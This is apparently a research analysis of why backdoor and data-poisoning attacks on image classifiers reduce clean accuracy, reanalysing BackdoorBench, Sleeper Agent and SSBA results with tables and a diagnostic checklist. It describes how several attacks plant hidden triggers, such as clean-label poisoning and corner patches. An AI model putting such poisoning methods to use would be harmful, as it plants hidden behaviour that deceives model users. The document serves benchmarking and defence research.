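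The single-pixel result contrasts with the 5.09-point drop in clean accuracy that BackdoorBench reports for a one-pixel BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10. The datasets alone may not explain the difference, because the blind attack balances the clean and backdoor losses during training, whereas BadNets only adds poisoned images.

### A second doubtful baseline

*Sleeper Agent* (2021) also reports large drops on full ImageNet. It introduces a clean-label attack whose trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker slightly alters images of the target class so that training on them pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on mislabelled images containing the trigger would. The trigger, a small colourful patch, then makes the network misclassify images from one chosen source class.

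With 0.05% of the training images altered, clean accuracy fell 1.92 points for ResNet-18 (from 69.76% to 67.84%) and 3.28 points for MobileNetV2 (from 71.88% to 68.60%). The backdoors worked only 44% and 41% of the time, respectively.

The benign accuracy figures in *Sleeper Agent* probably come from ready-made models. The paper gives error ranges only for the poisoned ImageNet networks, and its attack started from pretrained models in torchvision, a public software library. The poisoned networks were trained from scratch for 80 epochs with their own schedule and image cropping. If the benign networks came from torchvision, the accuracy difference combines the effects of the attack and the training recipe.

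The size of the loss also suggests that the training recipe caused it. The altered images keep their correct labels and belong to a single class. Even if the network misclassified every clean image of both the source and the target class, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 points. For CIFAR-10, *Sleeper Agent* reports repeated benign runs with error ranges. Altering 1% of the images there lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points for ResNet-18 and 0.16 for MobileNetV2.

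### Subsets with 50 and 200 classes

Training on a subset of ImageNet takes less compute and allows higher poisoning ratios. For the SSBA experiment, Li and colleagues randomly chose 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images and 50 test images each. They poisoned 10% of the training set, which added about 10,000 triggered images to a target class of 500, a ratio of twenty to one. This is far beyond what Wu and colleagues thought suitable for full ImageNet.

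Clean accuracy changed little from the benign ResNet-18's 85.8%. It was 85.9% with BadNets, 85.1% with the blended attack and 85.5% with SSBA. SSBA's drop was between 0.2 and 0.4 points for three other target classes and 0.7 points with an encoder trained on faces. The margin of error for each drop is about one point, so no single result proves that the loss is below the limit. All seven results are below it, which is stronger evidence, although they are all compared with the same benign run.

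Li and colleagues' networks may have lost little accuracy despite the imbalance because they started from pretrained weights. Training lasted only 30 epochs at a low learning rate, and 85.8% would be very high for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 200 classes with 500 images each. A network that already recognizes the classes may lose less accuracy when one of them contains many mislabelled images. The result therefore doesn't show that 10% poisoning would be harmless in training from scratch.

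The one subset result above the limit comes from *SGBA* (2021), which introduces an attack meant to evade backdoor detectors. It used a ResNet-50 and 50 classes with 400 images each. The benign model reached 93.72% and the SGBA model 92.41%, a drop of 1.31 points. But a BadNets model in the same test reached 96.24%, 2.52 points above the benign model. A backdoor is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so either the benign model was poorly trained or the results vary widely between runs. SGBA's true drop could therefore be well below or well above one point.

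### The ImageNet figures together

In full-ImageNet experiments that included a benign model, the largest average drop in clean accuracy for a working backdoor trained from scratch was 0.05 points, and the largest single drop was 0.67 points. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. These attacks either poisoned less than 1% of the data or controlled the loss function, so they don't show how higher poisoning ratios would affect accuracy on 1,000 classes.

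The first table covers full ImageNet. It leaves out the six universal backdoors that failed.

| Baseline | Attack | Network and training | Poisoning ratio | Benign accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same experiment | Blind, nine pixels | ResNet-18, from scratch | Set by training code | 65.3 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 99 |
| Same experiment | Universal, grid | ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.16% to 0.62% | 68.49 | 68.91 to 68.94 | −0.45 to −0.42 | 80.1 to 95.7 |
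| Same experiment | Universal, blended | ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.39% to 0.62% | 68.49 | 68.77 to 69.78 | −1.29 to −0.28 | 74.9 to 92.9 |
| Same experiment | Random patch for each class | ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.62% | 68.49 | 69.43 | −0.94 | 100 |
| Same experiment | IU, averages | ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.16% to 0.62% | 69.71 | 69.66 to 69.72 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 72.0 to 93.8 |
| Model before fine-tuning | Blind, three triggers | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | Set by training code | 69.1 | 68.7 to 69.1 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 99 |
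| Probably borrowed | Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18, from scratch | 0.05% | 69.76 | 67.84 | 1.92 | 44 |
| Probably borrowed | Sleeper Agent | MobileNetV2, from scratch | 0.05% | 71.88 | 68.60 | 3.28 | 41 |
| Borrowed | BadNets, BackdoorBench | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.1% | 72.33 | 69.21 | 3.12 | 75.86 |
| Borrowed | Blended, BackdoorBench | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.1% | 72.33 | 69.24 | 3.09 | 98.59 |
| None | IU | ResNet-50 | 0.16% to 0.62% | **Missing** | 74.60 to 75.17 | Unknown | 79.35 to 93.75 |
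| None | IU | Vision transformer | 0.16% to 0.62% | **Missing** | 61.15 to 61.62 | Unknown | 5.10 to 75.37 |

The second table covers the subsets. The benign models come from the same experiments as the backdoored ones.

| Attack | Classes | Network and training | Poisoning ratio | Benign accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
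| BadNets | 200 | ResNet-18, probably fine-tuned | 10% | 85.8 | 85.9 | −0.1 | 99.7 |
| Blended | 200 | ResNet-18, probably fine-tuned | 10% | 85.8 | 85.1 | 0.7 | 95.8 |
| SSBA, main result | 200 | ResNet-18, probably fine-tuned | 10% | 85.8 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| BadNets | 50 | ResNet-50 | Unknown | 93.72 | 96.24 | −2.52 | 98.89 |
| SGBA | 50 | ResNet-50 | Unknown | 93.72 | 92.41 | 1.31 | 99.37 |

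## Why some drops exceed one percentage point

Four causes explain nearly all of the large clean-accuracy drops that Wu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10: a target class with no clean images left, triggers that act as wrong labels, unequal training, and single runs that went wrong. Only the first two come from the poisoned data. On PreAct-ResNet18, 15 of the 40 drops exceed one point. Ten of these come from training-controlled attacks, and most of that loss is probably due to the training schedule. Two come from clean-label attacks that left no clean images in the target class, and two from BadNets. The last is SSBA's drop of 1.02 points, which is too close to one point to need an explanation.

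### A target class with no clean images left

At 10% poisoning, a clean-label attack puts the trigger on every airplane in the CIFAR-10 training set, leaving no clean airplanes to train on. The network can fit this data by predicting "airplane" only when the trigger is present, in which case it misclassifies the clean airplanes in the test set.

If the network loses the target class completely and classifies everything else as well as before, the drop is

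$$\Delta = \pi_t A_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is the target class's share of the test images and $A_t$ is the benign model's accuracy on that class. Airplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If they are about as easy as the average class, PreAct-ResNet18 should lose a tenth of its 93.90% and end up at 84.5%, or at 84.3% with the 2024 baseline of 93.65%. The table compares this prediction with the results for five networks at 10% poisoning. It omits EfficientNet-B3, whose training was too erratic.

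| Network | Benign accuracy (%) | Predicted accuracy without airplanes (%) | Label-consistent (%) | SIG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 84.5 | 84.59 | 84.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.56 | 86.9 | 86.87 | 87.01 |
| VGG-19 | 91.38 | 82.2 | 82.21 | 81.69 |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.82 | 78.1 | 78.68 | 78.63 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44 | 76.0 | 75.53 | 77.13 |

Nine of the ten results are within 0.6 points of the prediction, but the explanation is still an inference from the figures. Wu and colleagues point out that a clean-label attack can't poison more images than the target class contains, but they don't connect this limit to the nine-point losses. Turner and colleagues observed the failure directly when they poisoned a whole class.

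As on PreAct-ResNet18, the drop in accuracy from SIG on VGG-19 didn't depend on how well the backdoor worked. Clean accuracy was 82.20% with one wave (41.61% attack success) and 82.16% with five (99.50% attack success).

Fine-tuning results also support this explanation. Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence by training each backdoored model for another 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the training data. About 250 of these would be airplanes without a trigger, which the clean-label models had never been trained on. On PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 84.59% to 90.83% for the label-consistent attack and from 84.48% to 90.80% for SIG. It lowered accuracy for all 28 other data-poisoned models with this network.

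Before fine-tuning, the label-consistent model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network fits clean images less well at the higher ratio. Misclassified airplanes would explain most of the difference. A network that classified 99% of the other nine classes correctly but no airplanes would score 89%, so the 92% score suggests that this model still recognized some airplanes.

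An exhausted class has near-zero accuracy on the target class and normal accuracy on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the overall drop of about nine points is already a strong hint, but on other datasets the overall drop may be too small to notice. In GTSRB, for example, the target class makes up about 0.48% of the test set, or some 60 images, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose less than half a point. That share follows from a result for one defence, which made some GTSRB networks give every image the target label and score 0.48% on clean images.

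### Triggers that act as wrong labels

If the network can't detect the trigger on a picture of a dog relabelled "airplane", the picture is just a mislabelled dog. The network can memorize it as an exception or become more likely to classify any dog as an airplane. Both can cause errors on clean images, especially those the network already classified with low confidence.

If this explanation is right, triggers that the network learns less well should reduce clean accuracy more at the same poisoning ratio. The table shows the drops, in percentage points, for the four data-poisoning attacks that change labels, at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Attack success is in brackets.

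| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.43 (99.9%) | 0.09 (99.7%) | 1.21 (99.1%) | 0.45 (98.8%) | 1.01 (98.8%) |
| Low-frequency | 0.71 (99.3%) | Not tested | 2.44 (93.9%) | 2.50 (91.7%) | 1.71 (96.6%) |
| SSBA | 1.02 (97.9%) | 0.26 (97.6%) | 1.90 (91.9%) | 2.64 (84.1%) | 2.60 (85.1%) |
| BadNets | 2.58 (95.0%) | 1.98 (94.1%) | 2.02 (95.9%) | 2.49 (89.7%) | 1.99 (93.4%) |

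The six backdoors with success rates of at least 98.5% lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.65 percentage points, while the other thirteen lowered it by an average of 2.01. On PreAct-ResNet18, ViT-B/16 and MobileNetV3-Large, attacks with higher success rates always had smaller drops. The pattern was less consistent on VGG-19, where SSBA had the lowest success rate but not the largest drop.

This relationship holds only between attacks with the same poisoning ratio. At a ratio of 0.1%, BadNets hardly worked, but it added only 50 wrong labels, too few to lower clean accuracy much.

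Comparing BadNets squares of different sizes is more controlled, because the attack stays the same. With a one-pixel square, PreAct-ResNet18 still classified 33.90% of triggered test images correctly.

Random cropping may explain why small squares are hard to learn. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to the image and then cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. There are nine possible positions in each direction, or 81 in total. The example command on the code page by Wu and colleagues puts the white square right in the bottom right corner, where cropping can easily remove it. For a square with sides of $s$ pixels, where $s$ is at most 5, the share of windows that contain no part of it is

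$$h(s) = 1 - \left(\frac{4+s}{9}\right)^2$$

If cropping removes the whole trigger square from a poisoned training image, the image becomes an ordinary one with a wrong label, unless it already belonged to the target class. The table compares how often this happens with the drops in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attack success in brackets.

| Side of the square (pixels) | Windows without any of the square | Drop on PreAct-ResNet18 (points) | Drop on VGG-19 (points) |
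|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 5.09 (64.6%) | 5.59 (76.4%) |
| 2 | 56% | 3.70 (90.2%) | 4.12 (93.8%) |
| 3 | 40% | 2.58 (95.0%) | 2.63 (95.8%) |
| 4 | 21% | 1.78 (96.9%) | 1.88 (96.7%) |
| 5 | 0% | 0.66 (97.9%) | 1.51 (97.0%) |

On PreAct-ResNet18, each additional 10% of windows without the square is associated with about 0.6 points of lost accuracy. Halving the poisoning ratio from 10% to 5% halves the number of wrong labels, and the drop for the 3 × 3 square also fell by about half, from 2.58 to 1.26 points.

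The cropping explanation is only partly documented. Wu and colleagues also attributed the slow learning of the BadNets patch to augmentation, and Turner and colleagues had trouble with corner triggers for the same reason. But BackdoorBench's published settings don't specify the kind of augmentation, so the calculation above assumes the common kind. Any steadily falling series of drops would fit that calculation fairly well.

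The vision transformer's 1.98-point drop in clean accuracy under BadNets is harder to explain by cropping. Enlarging the triggered images to 224 × 224 makes the trigger square 21 pixels wide, so a four-pixel shift could not remove it if cropping came after the enlargement.

Another possible reason is that some clean photographs already have a white corner. Adding a white square there doesn't change the image, so the network can't learn different answers for the triggered and clean versions. For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a corner that was always dark. A larger white square would occur less often by chance, so this explanation also predicts smaller drops for larger squares. Repeating the test with a patterned square that never occurs in clean images would help separate the two explanations.

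The GTSRB results are weaker evidence that trigger size affects the drop. On PreAct-ResNet18, the drops mostly shrink as the square grows, but VGG-19 shows no such trend. The benign VGG-19 model had an accuracy of 95.84%, while the backdoored models ranged from 94.35% with a 4 × 4 square to 96.17% with a single pixel.

The best sign of this cause is a drop that grows with the poisoning ratio and shrinks when the attacker makes the trigger easier to detect. The model should also misclassify clean images as the target class disproportionately often. Wu and colleagues include a tool that counts how often a model confuses each pair of classes, which readers can use to check for this pattern in the downloadable models.

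### Training that differs from the baseline's

Training usually makes large updates to a network's weights early on and small ones at the end, when the network settles into a good solution. If training stops while the updates are still large, accuracy tends to be lower, with or without a backdoor.

BackdoorBench's WaNet and input-aware runs may have stopped in this state, because 100 epochs would end before the first cut in the classifier's learning rate took effect. The input-aware classifier may get only 75 epochs, because the settings reserve 25 for the part of the generator that makes the mask, and the formula for the amount of computation subtracts these from the total.

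The number of epochs is uncertain without a training log, because Wu and colleagues don't list a separate number for these two attacks. The learning-rate schedule also includes later cuts that a 100-epoch run would never reach. The schedule may have come from the attacks' original code, since Nguyen and Tran divided WaNet's learning rate by ten after every 100 epochs and trained until the network stopped improving.

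The fine-tuning results suggest that the networks had not finished training. Fine-tuning lasted another 100 epochs, with a learning rate that fell towards zero. The table shows clean accuracy on PreAct-ResNet18 before and after fine-tuning, with attack success in brackets.

| Poisoning ratio | WaNet before | WaNet after | Input-aware before | Input-aware after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.25 (89.73) | 93.48 (17.10) | 90.67 (98.26) | 93.12 (1.72) |
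| 5% | 91.76 (85.50) | 93.47 (31.32) | 91.52 (90.20) | 93.12 (89.34) |
| 1% | 90.65 (12.63) | 93.61 (0.68) | 91.74 (79.18) | 93.14 (77.68) |
| 0.5% | 91.27 (1.12) | 93.99 (0.76) | 90.66 (56.06) | 93.22 (75.64) |
| 0.1% | 92.18 (0.78) | 93.49 (0.74) | 91.94 (47.32) | 93.05 (56.61) |

All ten models gained between 1.1 and 3.0 points. BadNets at 10% poisoning, by contrast, fell from 91.32% to 89.96%.

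In the input-aware results at 5%, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 1.60 points and hardly changed attack success, so the backdoor can't have required most of the original accuracy loss. At 0.5%, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 2.56 points and also strengthened the backdoor.

Estimating the remaining drop fairly would require a benign model with the same fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues don't report. The six data-poisoned models with only 50 poisoned images are a reasonable substitute. After fine-tuning, their clean accuracy averaged 93.63%, compared with 93.61% for the WaNet models and 93.13% for the input-aware models. By this comparison, the remaining drop is close to zero for WaNet and about half a point for the input-aware attack.

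Retraining from scratch also suggests that the larger drops come from how the attacker trains the network rather than from the poisoned data. Spectral Signatures, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, removes training images that look suspicious and trains a new network on the rest. At 0.5% poisoning, the new networks reached clean accuracies of 92.94% on WaNet's data and 92.98% on the input-aware attack's data. These two training-controlled attacks no longer stood out from the six data-poisoning attacks, which gave between 92.68% and 93.26%. The input-aware attack still succeeded 60.34% of the time after retraining, so the defence had not simply removed its backdoor.

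Wu and colleagues suggest a different reason for WaNet's drop in clean accuracy, which is that the backdoor can affect how the network learns clean images. They based this on a measurement of how sharply a model's error on clean images rises when its weights change slightly. The rise was unusually sharp for WaNet. The backdoor may be responsible, but the measurement doesn't show that it is, because WaNet's training also differs in its schedule and its extra warped images.

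Unequal training typically produces a drop that is largely unrelated to the poisoning ratio or attack success. The drop should disappear when the benign model is trained on the same schedule as the backdoored one. This is a better test than fine-tuning the backdoored model, because fine-tuning can itself lower accuracy. On the vision transformer, it reduced the five data-poisoned models to between 33% and 45% accuracy. Using another group's benign accuracy, as BackdoorBench does in its ImageNet comparison, also makes the training unequal, in a way that fine-tuning can't correct.

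### Runs that went wrong

Training sometimes ends in a poor solution by chance, and when a table reports only one run per setting, readers can't tell whether a drop in clean accuracy came from such a failure or from the attack itself. The clearest example is the input-aware attack on VGG-19 at 10% poisoning, where clean accuracy was 77.69%.

The 77.69% result can be compared with nine other input-aware models that use the same network. Four were trained at lower poisoning ratios and had clean accuracies between 89.32% and 89.52%. The other five come from a test of mask density, in which the default density gave 88.48% and the other four densities gave between 88.54% and 89.11%. The nine models average 89.04%, with a standard deviation of 0.40 points, so the 77.69% result is more than 11 points below the average.

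No other cause explains this gap well. The input-aware attack leaves most of the target class without a trigger, and even misclassifying every image in that class would lower accuracy by only about nine points. Wrong labels are also an unlikely cause, because the backdoor worked on 94.59% of triggered images. The training schedule probably lowered all ten models' accuracy somewhat, but it can't explain why one did so much worse than the rest.

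Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 1.06 to 1.61 points at the four lower poisoning ratios but lowered it from 77.69% to 74.74% at 10%. The Spectral Signatures defence trained a new network on most of the data from the 10% case, and this network reached 87.22% clean accuracy with 84.71% attack success. The poisoned data therefore did not make an accuracy as low as 77.69% unavoidable.

Wu and colleagues don't comment on this result, so calling it a failed run is an inference. They do report that one defence trained unstably on this VGG-19 but stably on the version with batch normalization.

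A drop caused by a failed run stands out from results with similar settings and disappears with a new seed. A drop that keeps recurring has another cause. Several seeds are still necessary when an attack often fails, because the attacker has to accept those failures. Reporting the median drop and the share of failed runs would describe such an attack better than reporting the mean, which one collapsed network can dominate.

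### How to diagnose a large drop

These checks use figures that a benchmark often publishes already, so they come before any new training:

1. Recalculate the drop from a benign model with the same network and benchmark version, and add the margin of error.
2. Compare the result with neighbouring poisoning ratios and any repeated runs. An isolated low value suggests a failed run.
3. For a clean-label attack, work out what share of the target class carries the trigger. If it is nearly all of the class, compare the drop with $\pi_t A_t$.
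4. Compare the two models' learning rates, epochs and augmentation. If they differ, look for results from further training or retraining, and compare them with other attacks that had the same treatment.
5. If the training matches, check whether the drop grows with the poisoning ratio and shrinks with a stronger trigger. If it does, wrong labels are the likely cause.

With 5% poisoning, the input-aware attack on MobileNetV3-Large had a success rate of 81.37% and a clean accuracy of 74.68%. The benign network reached 84.44%, so the drop is 9.76 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. At first glance, this looks like the result of an exhausted target class, which would lower accuracy by about 8.4 points.

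Accuracy also dropped sharply at other poisoning rates, so a single bad run doesn't explain this result. The drop was 7.09 points at 10% poisoning, 3.64 at 1%, 5.74 at 0.5% and 7.53 at 0.1%. These drops don't follow the poisoning rate, and at 0.1% the backdoor succeeded only 7.79% of the time. The input-aware attack can't have used up a class's clean images either, because it changes labels and adds its trigger to only a small share of the airplane images.

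The input-aware model's training schedule differs from the benign network's, so the fourth check applies. Fine-tuning raised the model's clean accuracy from 74.68% to 79.10%. The same treatment lowered the six data-poisoned models at this ratio to between 78.11% and 79.71%, so the input-aware model ended up level with them. A new network that the Spectral Signatures defence trained on the attack's data reached 79.26%, within the range for the other attacks (77.75% to 80.17%). Its backdoor still worked 71.50% of the time.

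The 9.76-point drop therefore most likely comes from the training procedure, with some additional variation between runs. Training a benign MobileNetV3-Large with the input-aware schedule and several seeds would test this. If it also scored around 75% to 81%, the backdoor would account for little of the drop.
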